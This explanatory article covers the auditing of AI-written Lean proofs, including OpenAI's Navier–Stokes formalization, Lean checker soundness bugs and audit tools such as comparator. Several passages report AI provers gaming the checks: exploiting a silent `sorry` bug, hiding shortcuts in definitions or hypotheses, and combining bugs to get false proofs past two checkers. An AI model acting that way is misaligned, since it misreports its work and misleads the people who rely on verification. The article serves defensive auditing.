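The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. On the right are friction, with viscosity ν > 0, the push of the pressure, and an outside force f such as gravity. Fefferman asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

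| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every allowed starting flow has a smooth solution for all time |
| B | A pattern that repeats in every direction | None | The same |
| C | All of space | Smooth | For some starting flow and force, no such solution exists |
| D | A pattern that repeats in every direction | Smooth | The same as C |

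An erratum to the text adds that the pressure must also repeat in the repeating versions. Without this condition, a fluid that starts at rest, with no outside force, could have velocity (g(t), 0, 0) at every point for any g with g(0) = 0. Both equations hold if the pressure is −g′(t)x₁, where x₁ is the first coordinate of position. If g(t) = t/(1 − t), the speed becomes infinite at time 1. A formal version that omitted the pressure condition and required only a flow with unbounded speed would therefore have a trivial proof. This flow would not prove D, because D requires that no smooth solution exists, and a fluid that stays at rest is a smooth solution here. Google DeepMind's version includes the correction.

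OpenAI's announcement of 8 September 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, states that its agents proved C and D. A separate model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours formalizing the proof in Lean and verifying the formalization. According to the main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, for every viscosity there is a smooth force that makes a fluid initially at rest reach unbounded speeds at time 1 while its kinetic energy stays bounded. The theorem also requires the force to act only in a bounded region and for a limited time.

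This fits the wording of C closely. A fluid at rest is an allowed starting flow, and a force confined to a bounded region satisfies Fefferman's requirement that the force die away quickly at large distances and late times. Proving C requires showing that no smooth solution with bounded energy exists, but the construction gives one solution that breaks down. OpenAI fills this logical gap with a uniqueness argument, which shows that any other candidate would have to agree with the constructed flow until it breaks down.

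A formal version could most easily go wrong in its conditions on the force. Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if one defines f as whatever makes the two sides equal. The difficulty is keeping f smooth, as a simpler equation shows. For x′ = −x + f, the function x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1, is a solution only if f = 1/(1 − t)² + 1/(1 − t), which also becomes infinite. For x′ = x² + f, the same x is a solution with f = 0, because x² supplies the growth. The term (u · ∇)u plays a similar role in a fluid, and OpenAI had to find a flow whose infinite terms cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth. If a formal version of C didn't require a smooth force, one could prove it immediately by choosing a jagged force, which no smooth flow can balance.

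Leaving out the requirement that the force die away would be just as bad. A force that pushes fluid in circles around an axis, and pushes harder farther from the axis, would set so much distant fluid in motion that no flow with bounded energy could satisfy the equations. That would prove the altered C without the kind of breakdown the problem is about. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the description of its Lean code, mentions only "smooth initial data and forcing" in its summary of the theorem for all of space, so a reader has to look for this condition in the Lean definitions.

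If A is false, C follows by taking the force to be zero. But A and C could also both be true, since every unforced flow might stay smooth while some forced flow breaks down. OpenAI's theorem therefore answers the official question without deciding A. As Gusev and Bernal Neira point out, most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version without a force. They also report the Clay Institute's statement on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled". Even if the Lean statement is faithful, a headline that says only "Navier–Stokes solved" leaves out the force.

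### Two estimates that differ between the paper and the code

The 166-page paper uses many lemmas to reach its theorem, and the Lean code doesn't always prove the same ones. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the code proves the theorem but deny that it certifies the argument in the 166-page paper.

In a small experiment, they gave a chatbot a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid formal proof, so Lean certified the theorem although the written proof was wrong. In a second test they supplied a correct proof, and the Lean version followed a different argument.

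An AI system's formal proof may well differ from the written proof it is based on. The system writes a formal proof using the written one as a guide, submits it to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this process rewards staying close to the written proof, so if a step there is wrong, or merely awkward to formalise, the system can get past it by proving something else.

The first mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues report concerns estimate (8.19), which bounds the result of reversing an operation N. This operation differentiates a function in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1). The functions repeat in two directions, so each is a sum of waves with whole-number frequencies k = (k₁, k₂). Reversing N means dividing each wave by a constant multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. For k = (12, −5) this number is about −0.03, so dividing by it enlarges the wave roughly 34 times, ignoring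 the constant. The enlargement is at most proportional to the size of k.

To control the first m derivatives of the result, the paper requires control of m + 4 derivatives of the original function F, while the Lean code requires m + 5. In symbols, the two bounds are

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄ in the paper and ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅ in Lean,

where the subscript says how many derivatives the measure of size includes, and C and K don't depend on F. Requiring an extra derivative makes the Lean estimate weaker.

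The paper's estimate is correct by a count of powers of |k|. Taking m derivatives multiplies a wave by up to |k|ᵐ, and reversing N contributes another factor of |k|. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave's original size is at most proportional to 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so its contribution is at most proportional to 1/|k|³. The number of frequencies of size about n is proportional to n, so the total behaves like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is finite. The Lean proof has 1/|k|⁴ here, which makes the sum converge more easily but uses one more derivative.

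The second mismatch is larger. Estimate (10.19) belongs to the uniqueness argument, which takes the difference w between two supposed solutions and shows that it is zero. Part of the argument bounds the effect of pressure near the edge of a region of radius R. If B measures the size of w in that region and A measures how steeply w varies there, the bounds are

(C/R) · [(B + 1)B^½ + R^(−¾)B^¾] in the paper, and

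C · [(B^½ + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^¾] in Lean.

The last terms agree once the paper's is multiplied out, but the Lean bound also involves A. The paper bounds B in terms of A but not the reverse, so its bound can't be recovered from the Lean one. The paper's proof cites a published theorem about the operators that link pressure to velocity, while the Lean proof uses an easier version and compensates with an inequality involving the slope of w, which introduces A. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every time before the breakdown and the paper's holds at almost every time.

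Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof uses its own estimates. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. OpenAI describes the code as formalizations of the "results" in its papers, which is a fair description of the main theorem. The objection matters to mathematicians who want to use the written argument. Anyone who needs (10.19) for another problem can't cite the Lean code for it, and has to check the paper's proof or use the Lean bound instead.

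Intermediate results like this are harder to check against their formal versions than famous theorems are. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow observes that an ordinary referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches some lemma in a preprint. Many people have written down the Navier–Stokes problem, but (10.19) exists only in OpenAI's paper. AI systems can help find mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues asked a chatbot about each estimate, it described the discrepancy in a little over three minutes, but they still had to confirm it by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming. Translating the Lean proof back into English would raise the same problem, since someone would have to check that translation too.

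### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also make a much more general claim, that faithful autoformalization is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to write a program that can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such program exists.

Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook whose author picks a polynomial p from a long list and defines n as the smallest whole number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in whole numbers x₁ to xₖ. (Zero counts as a whole number here.) The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every whole number n, the smallest number the author describes doesn't exist and r is undefined. They hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate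 the passage in that case.

For p = x₁ + x₂ − n there is always a solution, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so r is undefined. A natural Lean translation still compiles because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. This makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and the algebra works.

Now suppose a translator had to decide for every polynomial whether n exists, and had a device that solved the halting problem. For each value of n, it could use the device to check whether a program searching for a solution would ever stop. Trying 0, 1, 2 and so on would eventually turn up a suitable n if there was one, but would otherwise go on for ever. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no method using the device can avoid this when the polynomials have at least nine unknowns besides n. The task gets harder without limit as definitions gain more alternating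 layers of "for every" and "there exists".

The theorem rules out a translator that always answers such passages with either a faithful translation or a correct refusal. A translator that sometimes answers "I don't know" is still possible, and Bastounis and colleagues say a trustworthy one would have to. The limit applies to any fixed procedure, so training a larger model doesn't remove it.

The theorem doesn't rule out a program that gives the right answer for a single passage. Either n exists or it doesn't, so a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" is correct. The difficulty is knowing which, and for x₁ + x₂ − n that took one line of algebra. Other cases may be very hard, or even impossible to settle from the usual axioms, but a human translator couldn't settle those either. Similarly, no program can decide every statement about whole numbers, but people and AI systems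 keep proving new ones.

The result also depends on a demanding idea of what a translator must do. A careful human translator who couldn't tell whether n existed would probably write "if such an n exists, then …" or list its existence as a separate claim to prove. This changes the text, since the author took n for granted, but readers can see the change and what remains to be proved. The theorem by Bastounis and colleagues is a good reason to distrust a system that translates everything it is given, but it gives no particular reason to doubt a statement such as C, whose definitions people can read one by one. The changes to (8.19) and (10.19) came from a prover that was free to choose its own lemmas, not from undecidability.

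### Unfaithful translation in practice

A project by Meta gives some evidence of how often translation fails. In spring 2026 the company said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations and around 500,000 lines of code. Bastounis and colleagues quote the reaction on the Lean forum. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized, but Jack McCarthy looked for one without a fatal error, found none, and put the accurate share at 0%. Brian Nugent examined an algebraic geometry book and found that the roughly 60% the system had proved was exactly the part already in Mathlib.

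These are critics' readings of two books, so they don't give an error rate for autoformalization in general, and newer systems may do better. But they suggest that AI checks for faithfulness can miss serious errors. Meta checked its translations mostly by asking other AI systems, and those checks let through a book in which McCarthy could find no accurate statement.

The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to how hard its statement is to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but Guu (2026) points out in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* that anyone can inspect the statement quickly, because it involves only positive integers, addition, equality and powers. The statement of Guu's own theorem is very hard to check.

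Guu's Lean theorem concerns the Monster, a finite group of symmetries with about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. The smallest space on which the Monster acts in a non-trivial way has 196,883 dimensions. The j-function, from a seemingly unrelated part of mathematics, has 196,884 as one of its coefficients. The theory called "moonshine" explains why these numbers differ by only 1. It uses an algebraic object called V♮, built in layers whose dimensions are coefficients of the j-function. The theorem states that the symmetry group of V♮ is the Monster and that the series recording its dimensions is j − 744. The Lean statement is only three lines long, but to understand it a reader has to understand the formal definitions of V♮, its symmetries, the j-function and the Monster, which come from two libraries too large to inspect quickly.

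The theorem is named "moonshineConjecture" in Lean, which could mislead. The conjecture that John Conway and Simon Norton made, and Richard Borcherds proved in 1992, covers more. It attaches a function to every element of the Monster and specifies which group of transformations leaves each function unchanged. While Guu was writing, one of the two libraries added a formal theorem about these functions, and Guu lists what it leaves out. The new theorem shows that each function meets eight analytic conditions, but the proof that these are equivalent to the usual geometric definition exists only on paper. It also shows that suitable groups exist, but not that they are the ones Conway and Norton named.

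The same library update included an independent formal proof of Guu's theorem. This second formalization is a limited check, because Guu's version relies on the same library's definition of V♮. If that definition were wrong, both proofs would contain the same error.

Both libraries contain the Griess algebra, a structure whose symmetries form the Monster group, but they describe it with different coordinates and bases. To join the libraries, Guu also had to construct a translation between the descriptions and prove that it preserves multiplication and the other structure needed. Such a proof shows that the two formal objects match, but a person still has to judge whether they are the object in the mathematical literature.

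That judgement can also go out of date. The libraries were written for different versions of Lean and Mathlib, so Guu had to update one, and the finished proof relies on a frozen copy of it. If the library's maintainers later correct a definition, the frozen copy will still compile with the old one. If Guu adopts the new version, the proof may compile even though a definition's meaning has changed. Guu calls the accumulation of unchecked meanings "semantic debt" and argues that only trusted maintainers, who reread the definitions whenever they change, can control it.

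## Running the formal check and auditing its result

Once someone has judged a formal statement faithful, software can check the proof. Lean does this in two stages, which a small theorem is enough to show:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor; exact h.right; exact h.left
```

The first line states that for any propositions p and q, a proof h of "p and q" yields a proof of "q and p". The second line proves this with tactics. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two, q and p, and each `exact` supplies a proof of one of them.

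In the first stage a part of Lean called the elaborator runs the tactics, fills in details the author left out, and writes the result as a single expression, or term:

```
fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

In the second stage, the kernel works out the term's type. Ordinary programming languages use types to catch errors such as a function returning text when it should return a number. In Lean, every proposition is also a type, and a proof of the proposition is a term of that type. Since h has type p ∧ q, h.left has type p and h.right has type q. And.intro combines proofs of two propositions into a proof of their conjunction, in the same order, so And.intro h.right h.left has type q ∧ p. The whole term is a function that takes any p, q and h and returns a proof of q ∧ p, which is what the theorem states. If the tactics had put h.left first, the result would have had type p ∧ q, and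 the kernel would have rejected it.

The kernel receives only the term, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a tactic or ten thousand agents produced it. A contributor to the discussion that Rute started points out that the elaborator is a large program with its own bugs, but a bad term that it lets through should still fail in the kernel.

This makes the kernel useful for training as well as for checking. AlphaProof, the best-known early example, learned by reinforcement learning, with Lean's acceptance or rejection of each attempt as the signal. According to the course notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, it solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only 5 of 609 contestants solved. But such training rewards anything that passes the check, including a trick, so the check has to cover more than whether a file compiles.

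### Rebuilding the proof

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain accidental errors, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. A proof can belong there even if the model had no bad intentions, because a trick learned by accident in training does the same damage.

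An audit starts with the source files, because compiled files supplied by the prover could contain anything. The auditor compiles the source with the versions of Lean and Mathlib that the prover used, since a proof that compiles under one version often fails under the next. The build should run in an isolated environment, because Lean files can contain programs that run during the build. A malicious program could take over the computer and make any later check on that machine unreliable.

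### Placeholders and axioms

Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a proof they haven't finished. This is convenient in a long project, but it means that a file can compile without proving anything:

```
theorem bad : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem worse : 5 = 2 + 2 := bad.symm
```

The kernel accepts both theorems. The elaborator turns `sorry` into an axiom called `sorryAx`, which proves any proposition. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) explains that the kernel treats this axiom like any other. Lean warns about the first theorem but not about the second, whose proof only swaps the sides of the first equation. If `bad` were in another file, a search of this one for "sorry" would find nothing.

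The command `#print axioms worse` exposes the gap. Lean traces everything the theorem depends on and replies:

```
'worse' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

For a finished proof, the list should contain no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones:

| Axiom | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| propext | Two propositions that imply each other are equal |
| Quot.sound | When one groups objects by a relation, related objects land in the same group, as 1/2 and 2/4 give the same fraction |
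| Classical.choice | If a type has at least one member, one can pick a member, even with no rule for picking it |

Together they imply that every proposition is either true or false, which ordinary mathematics takes for granted.

Any other axiom on the list is an extra assumption. If a file declares an axiom that asserts P, anyone can "prove" P by citing it. Adding an axiom can be legitimate, for instance when a proof relies on a published theorem that nobody has formalized. Rute allows for such cases but thinks every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Automated pipelines tend to be stricter. *LLM2Cert* (2026) describes one that rejects a compiled proof if it uses any axiom outside the standard three or if the theorem has changed since the start.

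If a project has many gaps, the check must also confirm that the prover didn't close one by opening another. *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark built from unfinished Lean projects, accepts a solution only if the number of placeholders for missing proofs falls by exactly one and the goals of the remaining placeholders stay the same.

A proof can also omit a step by assuming it in the theorem's hypotheses, which `#print axioms` doesn't check. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean to prove a theorem in quantum complexity theory. On 29 April only one `sorry` placeholder remained, yet 114 of the 283 target statements were still unfinished. In some of them, the agents had assumed the existence of an object that the lemma was supposed to construct. Such a lemma compiles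 and uses no suspicious axiom, but whoever applies it has to supply the object. When the group restored the intended statements, the number of placeholders rose from one to ten before falling to zero, so a rising count can mean that hidden gaps are being made explicit.

Sometimes the extra hypothesis is deliberate and public. Miller (2026), in *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation*, treats a formalization as complete when it compiles, contains no `sorry` and uses only the standard axioms. One corollary, on the limit of many interacting particles, assumes a stability estimate. Another theorem in the project supplies that estimate, but a reader who saw only that the corollary uses the standard axioms might not notice the assumption.

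The list of axioms does not reveal a shortcut hidden in a definition. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that a group of research agents used such shortcuts to get 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted.

### Comparing with a trusted statement and replaying the proof

The auditor then compares the submitted theorem with a trusted challenge file of the kind Rute proposed. The prover's version of the theorem, with its proof, goes in a separate solution file. Comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean, automates the comparison.

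Reservoir's *Comparator* sets out what the tool then does:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the build can change on the computer.
2. It exports the results to a format that other programs can read.
3. It compares the two statements, together with every definition they use.
4. It checks the proof's axioms against a list the auditor has approved.
5. It sends the exported solution through the kernel again.

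The auditor must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because the build could have altered the challenge file. Reservoir's benchmark *lean eval* also separates the solution from the challenge by letting solvers edit their own proof files but not the statement or the settings.

Comparator can't protect against a badly designed challenge. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and asks the prover to define a proposition A and prove that the hypothesis holds exactly when A does. The auditor expects A to be "true" or "false", but the prover can define A as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept that proof, so someone has to read any definition the prover was free to choose.

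The second pass through the kernel is necessary because a Lean file can register a theorem without submitting it to the kernel. In 2023 Jannis Limperg used Lean's own programming features to produce a proof of False, the proposition that should have no proof, and `#print axioms` did not detect it. A debugging option can also switch off the kernel's check. A simpler tool, lean4checker, catches such cases by reading Lean's compiled files and replaying the proofs in them. However, it relies on the format of those files being sound, so a skilled attacker could get around it by corrupting them. Comparator avoids this danger by working from the exported version, and it can run a second, independently written kernel to protect against soundness bugs.

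*AXLE* (2026) describes a cloud service whose standard check looks for placeholders and extra axioms but omits the replay, on the grounds that AI-written proofs rarely register unchecked theorems. Replay takes time, so skipping it is sensible when sorting through thousands of attempts, but a proof that other mathematicians will build on should get the full check.

### The audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs

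Gusev and Bernal Neira mention an audit in which 19 of 44 compiled proofs relied on a placeholder. The figures come from *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), which compares a proof-search method with asking the same model for many complete proofs. The method breaks a problem into smaller goals and spends more attempts on the plans that have done best so far.

One of the models was DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small open model trained to write Lean. Vamshi and Yang ran it on PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems from an undergraduate competition. Their software counted a proof as successful if it compiled and a scan found no `sorry`. They then added `#print axioms` to each of these proofs, recompiled them, and discarded any that depended on `sorryAx`.

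| Attempts per problem | Method | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Complete proofs | 13 | 9 |
| 32 | Search | 27 | 16 |
| 128 | Complete proofs | 18 | 10 |
| 128 | Search | 44 | 25 |

The cause was a tactic called `apply?`, which searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal. When it finds none, it leaves a placeholder and should report it. In some cases it left the placeholder without the report, so neither the compiler's messages nor the scan revealed it. DeepSeek's researchers had already documented the model exploiting this fault.

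The fault was well known by then, but Vamshi and Yang used a pinned version of Lean, 4.15.0, that still contained it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) dates the repair to version 4.20.0. Pinning a version makes a result reproducible but also preserves that version's bugs, so an auditor who rebuilds an old proof should check which bugs have been repaired since.

The same audit found no such proof from the two other models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover, or on the three other benchmarks. The rate of 19 in 44 therefore applies to one model on one set of problems. The audit also barely changed the comparison between the methods. With 128 attempts, search solved 2.4 times as many problems as generating complete proofs did before the audit, and 2.5 times as many after it. But the unaudited figures greatly overstated how many problems the model could solve. A rejected proof is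 not evidence against its theorem, which may well be true.

### Proofs that contain a large computation

The kernel can calculate as well as compare types. For instance, it checks 2 + 2 = 4 by evaluating both sides. A proof can therefore include a program that its author has proved correct and have the kernel run it, as Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem does.

Running a program inside the kernel is slow. Lean has a faster method, usually the `native_decide` tactic, which compiles the program to machine code, runs it, and accepts the answer using an axiom that `#print axioms` lists as `Lean.trustCompiler`. A reader of such a proof has to trust both the kernel and the compiler, which is a much larger program and wasn't designed to verify proofs.

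The reader also has to trust shortcuts in the libraries. A Lean author can attach a fast version to a function that is slow to evaluate, and compiled code will use the fast one. Suppose the original function gives 0 for some input and the fast version mistakenly gives 1. The kernel can then prove that the value is 0 while compiled code "proves" that it is 1, and any statement follows from that contradiction. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that bugs of this sort, and bugs in the compiler itself, have led to proofs of False.

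Neither lean4checker nor comparator can check a proof that relies on compiled code, because they have no access to the compiler, so someone has to examine each use by hand. Kim Morrison did this in 2025 for olympiad proofs by the AI company Harmonic and found the uses acceptable, though some of the compiled programs had triggered runtime errors. The Lean Language Reference is less strict about compiled code inside established tactics, where the code a reader has to trust is at least fixed and vetted.

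Certificates often avoid the choice between a slow proof and a less trustworthy one, because the kernel runs only the short check, not the search. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) uses certificates in one of its formal proofs and runs all of that proof's finite computations inside the kernel.

### The certificate in the unforced Navier–Stokes proof

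On 20 November 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, released a 79-page proof that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls the result stronger than OpenAI's September theorem, which needed a force. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof depends on a numerical certificate.

Numbers with rounding errors can support an exact theorem if someone proves that a true solution lies near the approximate one. Take 1.4 as a guess at a solution of x² = 2, and let

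T(x) = x − (x² − 2)/2.8.

T leaves x unchanged exactly when x² = 2, and it moves 1.4 by only 1/70. Between 1.3 and 1.5, its slope, 1 − x/1.4, is at most 1/14 in absolute value, so T brings any two points in that range at least 14 times closer together. T therefore sends every point in the range to within 1/70 + 0.1/14, or about 0.02, of 1.4. If we start anywhere in the range and apply T repeatedly, the results stay in the range and converge to a single point that T leaves unchanged. This proves that x² = 2 has an exact solution there, without computing its decimal expansion.

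*On the non-uniqueness of solutions of the axi-symmetric swirl-free Navier-Stokes equations, II* (2026) describes this as a common approach to computer-assisted proofs about such equations. The guess there is a whole flow instead of a number, and bounding the equivalent of the slope can require a very large calculation. The guess may even come from a neural network, since the bounds alone prove that a solution is nearby.

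In late November, Hindustan Times reported that, according to the paper's repository, the certificate was not yet public. Without it, an outsider can check at most that the theorem follows if the certificate is valid. Once it is available, an auditor will need to find out how the Lean proof uses it. If the kernel checks the numbers, `#print axioms` should list only standard axioms. If compiled code checks them, the list should also include `Lean.trustCompiler`. A program outside Lean could also check them, but the proof would then have to assume the program's conclusion, either as an extra axiom or as a hypothesis of the theorem.

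## When the proof checker itself is wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent refutation of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean. But the proof was invalid because it exploited a soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement.

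### A fault in the kernel and another in nanoda

In a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, de Moura traces the fault to how the kernel handled certain inductive types. The definition of an inductive type lists the ways to build its members. A list, for instance, is either empty or an item followed by a shorter list. In a nested inductive type, members contain other members inside another structure, as in a tree where every branching point holds a list of smaller trees. For some nested types, the kernel skipped the type check on one argument, so it could accept an argument of the wrong type.

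This was very unlikely to happen by accident, because the part of Lean that reads ordinary source files checks the argument. Only a program that sends a declaration straight to the kernel avoids that check. De Moura calls the fault an implementation bug, meaning that the kernel's code departed from Lean's logic and that the logic itself was sound.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Anything follows from False, so anyone could have used the same bug to "prove" the Collatz conjecture or its negation. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report and released version 4.32.2 the same day. According to the release note, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the bug also worked against comparator. A proof that exploited it could therefore have passed the audit that Lean's developers recommend, unless the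 auditor had also run a current independent checker.

Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, checked the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a component from a structure, nanoda did not check the name of the structure's type. In Kumar's proof, the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

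Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair to the kernel, suggests that both faults surfaced in the same month because models strong enough to find them had become available.

De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the proof needed a different bug in each of two programs to pass, but that people who rely on it need current versions of both. That requirement makes it harder to audit an old proof that compiles only under a version of Lean with known bugs. The auditor can build the proof with the old version, export it, and run current checkers on the exported file, as long as they can still read the format.

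### Other faults found with AI

Kumar's discovery was one of several like it in 2026. Researchers using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven kernel bugs in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq. Three days before Kumar's announcement, Lean's developers had released a fix for a different soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, an attacker could use that bug only by running a program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program can already make Lean accept bad proofs by cruder methods, and comparator was not affected.

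The next full release followed on 10 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve changes to the kernel. Apart from the repairs for Hulin's and Kumar's bugs, three of the changes fix further soundness bugs and a fourth fixes a possible one. One of these three bugs could have made comparator accept an invalid proof if it ran without an external checker such as nanoda. Most of the other changes add checks that guard against mistakes nobody has found yet.

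It's hard to say whether so many repairs should make mathematicians more or less confident in the kernel. It is better than it was in June, and people are looking for its faults. But mathematicians relied on it while it still had the faults now repaired, and the rate at which models find new ones doesn't show how many remain.

Some faults lie outside the kernel. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which describes a fault it found in a Lean function while using GPT-5.6 to try out a code review method. The function extracts part of a text string. For a position far beyond the end of the string, its logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. A proof that used both results could derive a contradiction, and from it Fermat's Last Theorem.

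The kernel's evaluation was correct, so the false proof needed `native_decide`, the tactic that relies on compiled code. `#print axioms` revealed this by listing a fourth axiom, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, after the three standard ones. An auditor who searched only for the name `Lean.trustCompiler` would have missed it. Lean's developers merged a partial fix about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

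### Why two checkers can fail together

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept 1% of invalid proofs. If their mistakes are independent, a randomly chosen invalid proof gets past both with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. This estimate is reasonable for a prover that errs only by accident, but far too optimistic for one that keeps submitting proofs until one passes.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of invalid proof, and each of two checkers wrongly accepts ten of them, chosen independently at random. A prover that tries every kind will get past both checkers if the two sets of ten overlap. Each kind in the first set has a 99% chance of being absent from the second, so the chance of no overlap is about 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. The prover therefore has about a 10% chance of success, roughly 1,000 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the checkers' 1% error rates.

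Kumar's proof combined a different weakness in each checker, so it didn't need one that both shared. A prover that can always do this needs only one usable fault in each checker. Its success then depends on the chance that a checker has such a fault, which may be high even if the checker accepts very few invalid proofs. If that chance were 50% for each checker, and the faults were independent, the prover would get past two checkers 25% of the time and past five about 3% of the time. Extra checkers still help, partly because fitting five faults into one proof is probably harder than fitting in two, but they help much less than multiplying the original 1% rates would suggest.

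Reinforcement learning that uses a proof checker to assign rewards also searches for whatever the checker accepts, as did the AlphaEvolve runs that exploited loose scoring programs.

The independence of two checkers is also doubtful when programmers copy one from the other. The checker lean4lean, written in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the kernel's. Running lean4lean as a second check would not have caught this bug.

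### Testing 36 checkers on the same proofs

The Lean Kernel Arena is a website that runs proof checkers on a shared set of tests. In late November 2026 it had 36 checkers, including ones written in Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The tests consist of 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and some corner cases where either answer is acceptable. A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it doesn't support.

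The official kernel and nanoda were among the 27 checkers, out of 36, that accepted none of the invalid proofs. Nanoda rejected all 97, according to the site's page *Checker "nanoda"*. Lean4lean also rejected all 97, but it wrongly rejected seven valid proofs. Such errors are inconvenient but can't lead anyone to believe a false theorem.

Shared tests can reveal a fault quickly. Breitner (2026) opened the forum thread *Lean Kernel Arena* on 19 January, when the site was announced. Less than an hour and a half later, a user pointed out that the checker nanoda was accepting "theorems" whose statements weren't propositions. Nanoda now rejects the test case for this fault.

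The results also give some evidence on how independent the checkers are. Six of them, written in five languages, accepted the same invalid proof. Two pairs among the six have related names and probably share code, but that still leaves four projects with the same fault. Rewriting a checker in another language may remove errors that come from the first language, but it won't help if both programmers misunderstand the same rule or work from the same earlier program.

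One of the six, described on Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, was written entirely by an AI agent, Claude Code, in a new language designed for agents. The page calls the checker "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the checker accepted two invalid proofs, so the phrase describes a design aim rather than a guarantee.

Running several checkers no longer takes much time. On Mathlib, the Arena's largest valid test, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time and the fastest checker takes about one minute. That time is negligible for a result as important as the Riemann hypothesis, whose November 2026 proof went through several checkers. The Arena's main limitation is that its tests cover only the faults somebody has thought of, so a checker with a perfect score may still have others.

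### Checkers proved correct

A proof that a checker is correct can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Two checkers in the Arena, con-leche (written in Lean) and con-ron (written in Rust), come with such proofs. Neither accepted any of the invalid proofs. Each declined nine tests, six of which were valid, but both can check the whole of Mathlib, con-ron in about ten minutes and con-leche in 17.

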